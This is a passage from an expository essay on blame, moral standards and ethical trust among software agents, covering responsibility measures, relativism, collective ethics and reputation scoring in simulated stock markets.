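A group can be highly blameworthy for an outcome even when each member is only slightly blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. Each may justifiably believe that the others will overfish whatever he does, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness. Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have a degree of blameworthiness close to 1, because together they could have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide this collective blame among the members.

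One definition, from Chockler and Halpern, sets an agent's degree of responsibility at 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make its own choice decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote on the winning side mattered, so each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6. If fifty agents sell EDF shares at once and thirty sales are enough to crash the price, twenty others would have to hold back before any one seller made the difference, so each has a degree of 1/21. This measures each seller's share in causing the crash but doesn't account for how much the seller would have lost by not selling.

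*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) studies *responsibility gaps*, which are cases where nobody is responsible under a given definition. In its example, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and a gap occurs whenever at least one of them releases it. That makes sense if an agent is responsible only when it could have guaranteed a different outcome, because neither factory can stop the other from polluting. Under De Giacomo and colleagues' definition of passive responsibility, a factory that pollutes alone is responsible, and a gap remains only when both pollute and either release would have been enough to do the damage.

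One remedy is to hold the group responsible. Another is to hold an agent responsible for the gap itself. Suppose factory A decides first and factory B can see what it does. If A had held back, either there would have been no pollution or B would have been clearly responsible for it. By polluting first, A made it impossible to hold B responsible, and A can be held responsible for that. The paper examines how to determine whether a given number of such steps is enough to close the gap.

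### Whether software can deserve blame

*Individual and Collective Responsibility* distinguishes three senses of "blame". Saying that someone is to blame can mean that they caused the harm, that people resent them for it, or that this resentment is warranted. The first two senses apply more easily to software, since a trading agent can cause a crash and people can resent it for doing so. Whether their resentment would be warranted is disputed.

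Those who think software could deserve blame can point to organisations. Piovarchy (2023) notes in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* that many philosophers believe nation-states and corporations can act and have duties, though whether they can be morally responsible is a further question. If a corporation can be morally responsible, a program is not ruled out just because it lacks a human body or brain. A program might know that a safer option existed, be able to take it, and reject it to save a small fee. On this view, blame responds to the poor regard for others that such a choice shows, and the agent does not have to feel anything about it.

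The opposing argument also comes from the debate about groups. Scroll.in's *A new book asks who is responsible for corporate scams genocides* sets out the case that a collective has no mind, so it cannot have intentions or feel moral emotions when it learns what it has done. The same could be argued of a program. *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* analyses guilt and moral disapproval in terms of how agents attribute responsibility to themselves and others, but a program can derive the formula for guilt without feeling guilty. If blame is a demand for remorse, then it is misplaced when the agent cannot feel any, and "blameworthy" is only a convenient label for the result of a calculation.

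The second position is more convincing for traders of the French kind. Their beliefs are entries in a database, and their regard for others consists of rules that a programmer wrote. It would make more sense to resent the programmer or the owner. Mao and Gratch's program could assign responsibility to them, but only if the stored plan listed them as authorities over the trader. The question is harder for more capable systems, and neither the formula nor the logic can settle it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible".

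The calculation is useful on either view. Parker and colleagues show that agents that try to minimise the responsibility they might incur can often guarantee avoiding a bad outcome, sometimes even when they cannot communicate and none of them could prevent it alone. A blame score can also help an owner find a fault. A score of 0.64 after a crash means the trader knew of a much safer option and rejected it to save 2 in fees, so the owner should change how the trader weighs costs. If the trader caused the crash but scores 0 because it expected the same risk whichever option it chose, the owner should check its forecasts instead.

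## By whose standard one agent may judge another

A judge needs a standard before it can blame an agent for doing wrong. Suppose Little John robs a rich merchant and Friar Tuck sees him do it. They agree on the facts, but Tuck's moral rule forbids all stealing, while Little John's forbids only stealing from the poor. In the French models, a verdict is always relative to the beliefs, values and principles behind it, so the robbery is neither right nor wrong until someone chooses a standard. The standard could be the judge's own, the judged agent's, or one that both have accepted.

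### The judge's rules or the robber's

Philosophers have discussed the first two options as forms of moral relativism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* explains, *appraiser relativism* ties a moral judgment to the standards of the person who makes it, and *agent relativism* ties it to the standards of the person it is about. Blind judgment follows the first pattern and fully informed judgment the second. They give different results for the merchant:

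| Who robs the merchant | Appraiser relativism | Agent relativism |
|---|---|---|
| Little John | Wrong if Tuck judges, not wrong if Little John judges | Not wrong, whoever judges |
| Friar Tuck | Wrong if Tuck judges, not wrong if Little John judges | Wrong, whoever judges |

David Lyons argued in *Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence* (1976) that the appraiser version could lead to contradiction. When Tuck and Little John judge the same robbery, the theory accepts both verdicts as valid, although one seems to deny the other. A relativist can reply that Tuck means the robbery is wrong by his own rules, and Little John means it is not wrong by his. Both claims can then be true, but Little John no longer needs to deny what Tuck said.

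The French programs can avoid the contradiction in this way only if they keep track of whose ethics produced each verdict. In the notation of Boissier and colleagues, the belief that an action is ethically acceptable includes the action and the time but not whose ethics were applied. This causes no trouble as long as the judge doesn't share the belief, but if Tuck and Little John exchanged such beliefs, they would appear to contradict each other.

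Agent relativism avoids this problem as long as each robber has only one set of rules, but it judges robbers with stricter rules more harshly. If Tuck and Little John carry off the merchant's chest together, Tuck has done wrong and Little John has not, because only Tuck's rules forbid it. Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) describes a view that would accept this result, on which different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. The merchant might object that Little John escapes blame only because he expects less of himself, and that a robber with no moral rules would escape it entirely.

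A programmer can use either kind of judgment in a program without being a moral relativist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines moral relativism as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgments is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Someone who believes Tuck is simply right about stealing could still run the program with Little John's rules to find out what Little John would approve of.

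Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that saying someone morally *ought* not to have done something makes sense only if the speaker and that person share an agreement that gives the person a reason not to do it. His example was a contented professional killer, raised to despise everyone outside his criminal organisation. Harman thought we could call the killer an enemy, but that it would be odd to say he morally ought not to kill an outsider. On this view, the Sheriff of Nottingham could hunt Little John as an outlaw but could not tell him that he morally ought not to rob merchants. Friar Tuck could tell him that only if they both belonged to a group with an agreement about robbery.

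### Collective ethics

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2015), in *De l’intérêt de l’éthique collective pour les systèmes multi-agents*, considered how artificial agents might have such agreements. They call these agreements *collective ethics*, which their 2017 article defines as a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guide what agents do together, in either a temporary coalition or a lasting organisation. The 2015 definition also referred to the group's desires.

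In one example, Robin Hood and Little John notice that they have similar ethics and that robbing the rich would be easier together, so they form the Merry Men. The Sheriff finds other agents who think all stealing is immoral and forms the Soldiers with them to enforce a rule against it.

A collective ethics can be implicit or explicit. An implicit one exists only because the members' individual ethics are similar, and an observer has to infer it from how they act and judge. An explicit one is part of the organisation's description, so the organisation can require newcomers to accept it. Members can write an explicit ethics by combining their individual ethics or by arguing over proposals. A group that dislikes one part of an existing organisation's ethics can start a new organisation that keeps the rest. Cointe and colleagues think the main difficulty in doing this is identifying which part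 caused the objection.

Writing down the ethics their founders share would help the Merry Men notice a gap in it. The founders' rules favour giving to the poor and forbid taxing or robbing the poor, but no rule favours robbing the rich. Under Robin Hood's only principle in this version of the example, an action is rightful only if a moral rule favours it. The band's main activity, robbing the rich, is therefore not rightful. Once they noticed the gap, they could add a rule that favours robbing the rich or a principle that permits whatever no rule forbids.

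An agent can compare a group's ethics with its own before joining. Suppose Tuck finds the Merry Men's ethics close enough to his and joins, but keeps his rule against stealing. Cointe and colleagues cite research on human organisations suggesting that people try to avoid both the guilt of breaking their own ethics and the shame of breaking their group's. Tuck can expect guilt if he takes part in a robbery and shame if he refuses.

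Tuck could make an exception for the band, or the band could change its ethics for him. He could also set his own ethics aside while he is a member. If neither changes, Cointe and colleagues suggest that he do only what both ethics allow, which here means giving to the poor. The band could make this easier by considering members' ethics when it assigns roles, so that Little John robs the merchant and Tuck hands out the money. This would be acceptable under the model because Tuck's rule mentions only the act of stealing, but a rule against benefiting from theft would leave him very little to do.

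If the disagreement spreads until the collective ethics is no longer coherent, the organisation may split. Two organisations whose ethics have grown close may look for a consensus and merge. Cointe and colleagues suggest these possibilities for research but give no procedure for choosing among them.

Joining a group can also change how outsiders judge a member. Cointe and colleagues suggest that the Sheriff might revise his verdict on Tuck once Tuck joins the Merry Men, even though he has never seen Tuck steal. If Tuck only gives alms, the new verdict will be less accurate than the old one.

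### Blame as a fact about the society

In *Moral Systems of Agent Societies* (2016), the Brazilian computer scientist Costa calls the Sheriff's mistake *moral prejudice*, which means judging an agent by what the judge considers typical of its group instead of by what the agent did.

In Costa's account, each agent has a *moral model* of the agents around it. The model contains the agents and groups it covers, the norms that apply to them, facts about what they have done, judgments of those facts, and rules about when an agent may judge. A judgment assigns either praise or blame. The rule for blame is:

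`If ¬cmpl(cnd, mnrm) and prfrm_t(ag_j, cnd), then allowed[asgn_t′(ag_i, prfrm_t(ag_j, cnd), blm)]`

If agent *j* violates a norm at time *t*, agent *i* is allowed, but not obliged, to blame *j* for it at any time *t′*. When an agent blames another, it adds the judgment to its moral model as a fact, with a date and the name of the agent that made it.

Judging is itself conduct, so agents can judge one another's judgments. If the Sheriff blames Tuck on Tuesday for robberies that only Little John committed, Robin Hood can blame the Sheriff on Wednesday, provided that Robin Hood's norms prohibit blaming the innocent. The French model of 2016 kept no record of agents' judgments. Boissier and colleagues later borrowed Costa's idea of storing judgments as beliefs, but noted that he had not turned his architecture into a working system.

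Costa also proposes an answer to Lyons's problem. Each agent in his model decides for itself which statements are true, and two agents contradict each other objectively only when both take the position of an outside observer and present their own views as the truth about the society. Tuck and Little John can therefore disagree about robbery for years without an objective contradiction, unless both claim to speak for everyone. Costa expects this to matter most for artificial agents that act as intermediaries between human groups, because the people in those groups may make such claims.

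Costa goes further and argues that every moral judgment of an individual is a prejudice. He reasons that no judge has enough information to distinguish an agent from all others that are morally similar, so any judgment is really about a class of agents. This seems too strong, because under Costa's own rule Tuck needs only the robbery and a norm against stealing to blame Little John, and Tuck saw the robbery himself. The argument works better for judgments about what the judge did not see, such as Little John's motive or what he will do next. Costa still wants agents to model one another, because he thinks a group cannot exist without some mutual moral understanding.

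### When an agent should not judge

Costa's rule allows any agent to blame a wrongdoer, even if the agent has seen very little or has done wrong itself. In the French work, an agent's moral rules can stop it from judging others when it has too few observations. Cointe and colleagues suggest that an agent might also consider it immoral to judge another when it knows its own perception is unreliable. A trading agent that receives order data through a faulty connection would then have a moral reason, as well as a practical one, not to judge others.

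Boissier and colleagues connect a more lenient kind of restraint with the value of tolerance. A tolerant agent does form an image, its summary of another agent's conduct, but uses a low moral threshold until it has observed enough. It might accept morally indifferent actions at first and later accept only moral ones. This gives a newcomer some record on which others can base their trust, whereas an agent that nobody will judge yet may find no partners. A newcomer that intends to cheat gets the same benefit. This much tolerance would not lead Tuck to excuse Little John either, because theft is immoral by Tuck's rule, not indifferent. Tuck would excuse it only if he lowered the threshold so far that every action passed. Boissier and colleagues do not specify how many observations are enough.

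Another restriction philosophers have discussed concerns the judge's own conduct. Suppose Robin Hood robs a merchant in the morning, then blames Little John for robbing one in the afternoon. Little John may reply that Robin Hood lacks the *standing* to blame him, without claiming that his own robbery was right.

R. Jay Wallace, in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), argues that anyone who blames others is committed to examining their own conduct too. The hypocrite exposes other people to blame while protecting himself from it, and so treats his own interests as more important than theirs, which Wallace considers an offence against the equal standing of persons. Patrick Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), argues that people lose the standing to blame because they are not committed to the values they appeal to in condemning the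 act. This explanation also covers accomplices. If Robin Hood had helped to plan the afternoon robbery, he would lose his standing only because his involvement showed that he did not really care about the merchant's property.

Todd's account is easier to apply to software. It is doubtful that a program has an interest in avoiding blame, but a programmer can check whether its rules apply to itself. In the 2016 Robin Hood program, a moral rule names both the agent whose morals they are and the agent who acts, so someone could write:

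`-moral(robin_hood,A,steal,B) :- agent(A), agent(B), A != robin_hood.`

By this rule, Robin Hood considers stealing immoral for everyone except himself, and the program would accept the rule. A designer could forbid rules that exempt an agent by name but still allow exemptions for roles, since a physician may have duties that a bystander lacks.

An agent can also break a rule that it does apply to itself, for example because one of its principles lets a strong desire override the rule. Todd distinguishes hypocrisy from mere inconsistency, and an agent that records its own lapse and judges it as severely as anyone else's is at worst inconsistent. It may therefore condemn others for the same lapse, as long as it also condemns itself.

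An agent's standing to judge matters less when it is only supplying information. If a trader that places deceptive orders reports another for doing the same, the market authority should check the report and act on it if it is true. The first trader's record is a reason to doubt its honesty and to investigate it as well, but it doesn't change whether the second trader's orders were deceptive.

### One standard or many

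Agents that share a standard can combine what they know. Cointe and colleagues suggest that a group could aggregate its members' judgments into an ethical reputation for each agent. Suppose Little John's only actions are robbing ten rich merchants. The Sheriff reports that none of the ten robberies was acceptable, and a judge who objects only to robbing the poor reports that all ten were. The average is 50 per cent, which is not Little John's record by either judge's standard. If both judges used the same rules, any difference between their reports would come from what each had seen or believed, and a third agent could investigate it.

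A common standard also lets agents know in advance how others will judge them, and it protects people who never agreed to anyone's private ethics, such as the merchant. Human societies seem to work roughly this way. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, describes ethics as knowledge that members of a society generally share, and defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good intentions or behaviour from another. People can more easily know what to expect from a stranger who follows familiar rules.

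Agents could negotiate a standard rather than take it from a single designer. Nallur and Collier suggest this in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, arguing that designing an agent's ethics in advance will not be enough when several actors share moral responsibility for a situation. Negotiation would give the standard some authority over the agents that took part, but it would do less for the merchant if nobody represented him.

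The Soldiers illustrate the best argument for leaving agents with different standards. In the 2015 version of the example, Prince John and the Sheriff have only one moral rule, against stealing, and only nobles can levy taxes. If the Soldiers imposed this rule on everyone, Little John would be a criminal for taking a rich man's purse, while Prince John could take the same amount from a peasant as tax. No agent would have a rule against the tax. Robin Hood can condemn it only because his ethics differs from the official one. A mistake in a universal standard would affect every agent's verdicts, rather than just one agent's, and remove the critics who might have noticed it.

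Agents also act for people who are entitled to disagree. Cointe and colleagues hold that users should be able to choose the values of an agent that serves them as a tool. They contrast this with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's proposal that artificial agents need only four values: imitating the majority, dividing resources equally, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, and obeying the law. An agent that imitated the majority would rob merchants among the Merry Men and arrest robbers among the Soldiers.

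A compromise is to judge everyone by the rules their ethics share and leave the rest to each agent or group. In the 2015 example, all the main characters think it immoral to steal from the poor, since the rule against all stealing covers that case too. A judge could hold any of them to this without imposing a foreign standard. But the shared rules don't cover what the characters disagree about, which is robbing the rich and taxing the poor. A peasant could complain about the tax only to those who share Robin Hood's view of it.

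## From single verdicts to trust

Whatever standard an agent judges by, a single verdict is rarely enough for it to decide whether to deal with another agent. A fund's agent that sees a stranger buy nuclear shares once knows about only that purchase, but it needs some idea of how the stranger usually behaves before delegating a trade or sharing data. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* presents a model in which an agent forms this idea by adding up its own verdicts, and Boissier and colleagues give detailed definitions in their 2018 report.

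In the French model, trust is a disposition to cooperate with another agent, a definition that follows the work of Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. Trust depends on the judge's image of how well the other agent's conduct conforms to a given ethics. Earlier computer models of trust generally either calculated a number from past dealings or stored a lasting belief that an agent could use as a condition for cooperating. The French model calculates a number and then turns it into a belief.

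### Adding up the verdicts

The judge starts with the other agent's *behaviour*, meaning the actions that agent performed between two times, t₀ and t. It then takes four steps:

1. It tests each action for *ethical conformity*. An action conforms if the judge's own ethical judgment process classes it as rightful at the time it happened.
2. It computes the share of actions that conform, giving some actions more weight than others if it wishes.
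3. It converts this share into an image, such as "improper", "neutral" or "congruent".
4. If the image is good enough, it adds a belief that it trusts the agent.

The formula for the second step is:

`score = Σ weight(α) for α in EC⁺ / Σ weight(α) for α in EC`

EC is the set of actions the judge has assessed, and EC⁺ is the subset that conform. The score lies between 0 and 1. A weight can depend on how long ago the action happened, how serious its consequences were, or something else the judge cares about.

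Boissier and colleagues implemented the model on JaCaMo and used these ranges, which they describe as arbitrary:

| Score | Image |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Improper |
| From 0.4 up to but excluding 0.6 | Neutral |
| 0.6 or above | Congruent |

Elsewhere in the report they suggest 0.75 as the lower limit for "congruent". The choice matters because an agent with a score of 0.7 would be congruent by the other standard but not by this one. The last step, the trust function, is also open to choice. The model specifies only that it returns true or false for each agent. In the JaCaMo program, it returns true when the image reaches a preset threshold.

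The definition and the program differ slightly. The definition treats behaviour as a set, which contains each member only once, so if "sell EDF" is a single member, a trader that sold EDF forty times has the same behaviour as one that sold it once. The program avoids this problem by keeping a running count of trades.

### Ethical trust and moral trust

The steps above produce *ethical trust*, trust that an agent generally acts rightly by the judge's ethics as a whole. *Moral trust* covers only a chosen set of moral rules, such as those about honesty or the environment. The judge also picks a moral threshold, the lowest valuation that counts as conforming to those rules. A judge therefore has one ethical image of another agent but may have many moral images of it.

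The distinction is useful in a market because traders can behave well in one respect and badly in another. Cointe and colleagues separate policies about which assets to hold from policies about how to trade. A trader might buy only shares in companies with good environmental records and still mislead others with spoof orders. The fund's agent could trust that trader to manage a green portfolio but not to report prices truthfully.

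An agent's ethical image is not an average of its moral images, so a bad speculator can have a perfect moral record and a poor ethical one. Suppose the trader buys shares in a green company while their price is falling. The purchase is moral, so it improves the trader's moral image. But if the judge would have sold at that moment, the purchase is not among the judge's rightful actions, and the trader's ethical image gets worse.

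Moral conformity also has a problem with prohibitions. By definition, an action conforms to a rule only if the rule gives it a valuation at or above the threshold. Suppose the only rule is that buying nuclear shares is immoral, and the threshold is "amoral". Buying nuclear shares fails, as it should, but so does buying shares in a bakery, because the rule gives that purchase no valuation. Taken literally, the definition gives a score of 0 to a trader that has always obeyed the rule.

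A programmer could fix this by adding a rule that classes every other purchase as amoral. The obedient trader would then score 1. The programmer could instead ignore actions that no rule covers, but the obedient trader would then have no score, since the rule covers none of its actions.

### Giving recent actions more weight

Suppose a judge has seen five trades by the same agent, and only the last two conform to its ethics.

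| | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Trade 4 | Trade 5 | Score | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforms? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | | |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 | Neutral |
| Rising weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9/15 = 0.6 | Congruent |

The agent narrowly avoids an improper image when all the weights are equal. If the weights rise from 1 to 5, it barely earns a congruent image, and a judge that requires a congruent image will trust it. Boissier and colleagues suggest that a judge can express the value of forgiveness by giving high weights to the most recent observations.

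The same weights lower the score of an agent that behaved well at first and badly later. If the first two trades had conformed and the last three had not, equal weights would still give 0.4, but the rising weights would give 3/15, or 0.2, which is improper. This happens because the rising weights discount old good actions as well as old violations. A judge that wanted to forgive without this side effect could reduce only the weight of old violations.

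The JaCaMo program used equal weights, so a long record changes very slowly. An agent with 100 conforming trades and no others has a score of 1. If it then breaks the judge's ethics at every trade, its score after 66 violations is still 100/166, or just over 0.6, and its image stays congruent until the 67th violation makes it neutral.

Even then the judge might go on trusting it. Boissier and colleagues' trust plan adds a trust belief when an agent's image reaches the threshold, but it does not remove the belief when the image gets worse. They describe the plan as updating trust, so they clearly intended it to do both, but a programmer who copied only this plan would build an agent that never withdrew its trust.

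### Trust inside moral rules

Once a judge has trust beliefs, it can use them when it works out what is moral. For example, Boissier and colleagues propose that delegating a task supports the value of responsibility only if the agent that receives the task is ethically trusted. They also give the rule that it is immoral to be dishonest with an agent one trusts to be honest. In the notation for moral rules, this could be:

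`⟨{moral_trust(β, α, honesty_rules, moral)}, ⟨_, ¬honesty⟩, immoral⟩`

Here α is the agent that holds the rule, and β is the agent it is dealing with. The first part is the situation in which the rule applies, namely that α's moral image of β on the rules about honesty is good enough for trust.

Some existing investment policies depend on a belief of this kind. Cointe and colleagues mention that an asset manager in Islamic finance may exclude companies that sell prohibited goods and prefer to deal with other Islamic agents. The manager can apply the first rule by looking up what a company sells, but it needs a belief about the other trader to apply the second. An image could supply that belief if the trader's religious commitments are visible in its trades.

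Rules that depend on trust can make distrust last. Suppose two traders both hold the rule about honesty, but the first does not trust the second. The rule then gives the first trader no reason to avoid deceiving the second. If the first deceives the second, the second will record a dishonest act and may stop trusting the first, so the rule will no longer protect the first trader either. If the second then deceives the first, each will have good evidence that the other is dishonest, although they might have dealt honestly if they had trusted each other from the start. A separate rule against dishonesty towards anyone would prevent this, but trust would then make less difference to what the agents may do.

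An agent can have moral rules about trusting others as well as about judging them. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, call such a set of rules an ethics of trust and mention indulgence, intransigence and loyalty as values it might include. They give the example of a rule, based on a 1960 article by the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh, that it is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness. An agent with this rule would have to start with a low moral threshold and give recent conduct more weight. It would class the program's method, which weights all conduct equally, as immoral.

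### An ethical trader in a simulated market

The group tested these ideas in two stages, both on a simulated stock market. In the first, the 2016 asset-management experiment, agents did not yet judge one another. The experiment still matters for trust because it shows the kind of conduct a later judge would have to assess.

The order book matched buyers with sellers by price and could fill part of an order. If someone offered thirteen shares at a price at which another agent was bidding for eight, eight shares changed hands and the other five stayed on offer. Each agent began with a random portfolio worth about €500. There were three kinds of agent:

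- Ten random traders for each asset, which placed orders at random prices and volumes to imitate the noise of a real market. Each dealt in one asset only.
- Eight speculators with no ethics, which followed the price averages.
- Two ethical agents, which used the same strategy to work out which trades they desired and then applied their morals and principles.

Cointe and colleagues chose these numbers to create enough trading opportunities on a laptop.

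The ethical agents believed that Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment, had an FSC label, a certificate for responsible forestry. Trading Legrand supported the value of environmental reporting, so it was moral. Trading EDF was both moral and immoral by their environmental values. The agents had three principles, in this order of preference:

1. Do what is possible, moral, not immoral and desired.
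2. Do what is possible, not immoral and desired.
3. Do what is possible, moral, not immoral and not undesirable.

| Desired trade | Moral? | Immoral? | Principles it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legrand | Yes | No | All three |
| EDF | Yes | Yes | None |
| Shares the agent has no moral view about | No | No | The second |

All three principles exclude immoral actions, so the ethical agent never traded EDF, even though the fight against climate change was a moral reason to do so. A principle that weighed one environmental value against the other might have allowed the trade, but the agents had no such principle.

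Legrand was the only company whose shares an agent could trade morally without also acting immorally, so only a Legrand trade could satisfy the first principle. The strategy almost always called for buying or selling Legrand, and the agent did so whenever it could. When it had no money left to buy Legrand shares, or none left to sell, it fell back on the second principle and traded other companies' shares for profit. This fits the portfolio that Cointe and colleagues describe, which often contained Legrand and held various other shares in between.

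Under these rules, selling Legrand was as moral as buying it. An agent that dumped its Legrand shares in a falling market acted on the value of environmental reporting, and one that wanted to sell its EDF shares could not. Many real ethical investors would object to the first sale and want the second. The experiment showed that a few explicit rules could change what an agent traded, but a judge with a more ordinary view of green investment would have given this agent a poor image.

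### Three groups judge one another

In the second experiment, ethical agents also judged other traders. Boissier and colleagues created three groups of ethical agents, each with a different theory of the good, and added random traders, some dealing in one asset and others in every asset. The 2017 slides by Cointe and colleagues describe a set-up with a single market, six assets and random starting portfolios. Every agent received a notice from the market after each completed trade, and the agents then updated their images of the buyer and the seller.

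Boissier and colleagues followed the ethical scores that one judge gave the others over the course of a simulation. They report three patterns:

- Ethical agents with the same ethics stayed at similar scores.
- Random traders that had to deal in particular assets stayed at exactly 0 or exactly 1.
- The other agents' scores slowly approached a value that depended on their behaviour.

The first result is that the judge's scores put agents with the same theory of the good close together, as one would hope, even though the judge did not know their theories. It could not have worked them out, because agents with very different values can have the same proportion of conforming trades. For example, one might fail the judge's test half the time because it buys nuclear shares, and another because it buys shares in arms makers.

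The slow approach in the third result is partly due to arithmetic. When all trades count equally, one more trade can move a score based on ten trades by up to about 0.09, but a score based on a hundred by no more than 0.01. Scores calculated this way will settle down for any agent with steady habits, whether or not it has an ethics.

Judges in this program update an image only when a trade goes through, so they also miss the cancelled orders that spoofing relies on. Cointe and colleagues had listed spoofing among the harmful practices that a trader's morals might cover, and the market shows all orders to everyone. But in this version, a spoofer could still have a good score if the trades it completed were impeccable.

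### Traders without a choice

A deeper problem is that an agent's score can depend on the assets it can trade rather than on its choices, as happened with the random traders that scored 0 and 1. Boissier and colleagues explain that, from the judge's point of view, some of these agents could not do anything moral and others could not do anything evil. A trader whose only asset was a nuclear company broke the judge's ethics with every trade, while one that dealt only in a company with a green label could not break them. Neither had chosen its asset, and both placed their orders at random.

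The score therefore reflects an agent's opportunities as well as its character. A judge that required a congruent image would trust the second trader completely and never trust the first, even though both ran the same program. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that their model evaluates only whether behaviour conforms to an ethics and does not consider the agent's intentions.

The score of 1 is also hard to reconcile with the definition of ethical conformity. The judge's strategy favours either buying or selling a given share at any moment, and a random trader will often do the opposite. If the judge applied its own desires, it should find many of those orders less than rightful, even when the company is green. Perhaps the judge used the other trader's desires. In the 2016 experiment, the random traders' only desire was to behave randomly, so any order they placed would have satisfied it.

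The raw score of 1 is an excellent forecast of whether the second trader's next order will conform to the ethics of the fund's agent, as long as the trader stays with the same asset. It is a bad forecast if the trader's owner switches it to a nuclear company. Delegating a portfolio to the trader would be a change of this kind, because the trader would face choices it had never had.

A judge could correct for opportunity in the way that kappa corrects agreement for chance:

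`corrected score = (score − chance share) / (1 − chance share)`

The chance share is the proportion of the agent's trades that would conform if it picked at random among the options it had. Suppose trades in four of the six assets conform to the judge's ethics.

| Trader | Score | Chance share | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, nuclear company only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, green company only | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
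| Random, all six assets | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Ethical, all six assets | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The third row shows the most worrying problem with the original measure. An agent with no ethics would score about 0.67, which counts as congruent by the program's standard, so a judge would trust the agent. The correction lowers that score to 0. The correction also gives no score to the trader that could not have gone wrong. This is reasonable because the judge has no evidence about what that trader would do if it had a choice.

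A judge may not have the information needed to make this correction. The market publishes orders and trades, but a trader's options also depend on its cash, its holdings and its owner's instructions. A judge that wrongly thought the first trader could deal in all six assets would give it a corrected score of −2, far worse than random, and blame it for its owner's decision.

### Three out of four and 75 out of 100

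The weighted share also ignores how much evidence it is based on. An agent that conformed in 3 of 4 trades scores 0.75, and so does one that conformed in 75 of 100, although the second record is much better evidence of steady habits. An agent the judge has never seen trade has no score, because the formula divides 0 by 0. After a single trade, its score is either 0 or 1.

Researchers who study online commerce had dealt with this problem years earlier. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, described a way for sites such as eBay to turn customers' feedback into a rating. Their method treats an agent as having some unknown long-run rate of good behaviour. At first, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each observation then makes some rates more likely and others less so, and the result is a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how likely each rate is. If r is the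 number of good outcomes and s the number of bad ones, the average of this distribution is:

`E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)`

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one to the record. Jøsang and Ismail use the average for their rating, but a judge can also use the whole distribution to calculate the probability that the agent's long-run rate is at least 0.6, the program's lower limit for a congruent image.

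| Conforming trades | Simple share | Beta estimate | Probability that the long-run rate is at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None seen | Undefined | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 75 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Over 0.99 |

The beta estimate is 0.67 and 0.75 for the two records with the same simple share, and a neutral 0.5 for a newcomer. But switching to it would not be enough to make the French judges cautious, because a single conforming trade still gives an estimate of 0.67, above the limit of 0.6. To avoid trusting agents on so little evidence, a judge should use the last column and perhaps require a probability of 0.95.

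Jøsang and Ismail also discount old evidence, which resembles forgiveness. Each time new feedback arrives, the system multiplies the old totals by a *forgetting factor*, λ, between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, an observation counts for 0.9 after one more trade, 0.81 after two, and so on. The system needs to store only two totals, not the full history. If the French judge used these weights in its simple share, the agent that turned bad after 100 good trades would lose its congruent image after five violations instead of 67.

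Forgetting limits how confident a judge can become. With λ = 0.5, the weights of past observations never total more than 2, so even an agent with a perfect record can't get a beta estimate above 0.75. A judge therefore has to choose between noticing changes quickly and becoming confident about steady agents.

Jøsang and Ismail give more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that trivial deals don't influence a rating too much. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. A trader in the French market could exploit equal weighting of orders in much the same way. If it placed nineteen orders for one green share each and then one order for 1,000 nuclear shares, its score would be 19/20, or 0.95. Weighted by volume, the score would be 19/1,019, or about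 0.02.

Judges can also pool their evidence by adding their counts. Suppose one judge has seen three conforming trades out of four and another has seen 20 out of 100. Their shares of conforming trades average 0.475, which counts as neutral. If they add their counts first, the beta estimate is 24/106, or 0.23, which counts as improper and is much closer to the share they have jointly observed. This works only if they apply the same ethics and have seen different trades. In the simulated market every agent hears about every trade, so pooling would count the same trades twice.

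None of this solves the problem of opportunity. A trader that picks at random, but has only a green company to trade in, would have a beta estimate of 101/102, or 0.99, after 100 trades. The method would make the judge more confident in a score that doesn't measure how the trader would choose if it had other options.

### What the experiments left unmeasured

Neither experiment tested whether trust led to better cooperation. The second recorded how scores changed, but Boissier and colleagues report no comparison between agents that acted on their trust beliefs and agents that ignored them. That comparison would also have been difficult to make in the market. An order book matches orders by price, regardless of who placed them, so a trader cannot reserve its shares for an agent it trusts. It could only check the names on the waiting orders and hold back when the match would be with an agent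 it distrusts. A task that one agent has to delegate to another would be a better test, because the judge could compare the results of delegating to trusted and untrusted agents.

The cost of ethics is also unknown. Cointe and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they could not yet say how much an ethical agent gives up in returns compared with a state-of-the-art trading strategy, or how a population of ethical agents would affect a market. A simple first comparison could use their *hedonic* agent, which goes through the whole ethical judgment process but has no moral rules and only one principle, to do what it desires. If a hedonic agent and an ethical agent started with the same portfolio and traded in the same conditions, the difference between their returns over many runs would estimate what the moral rules cost.

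## Choosing partners among agents with different moral theories

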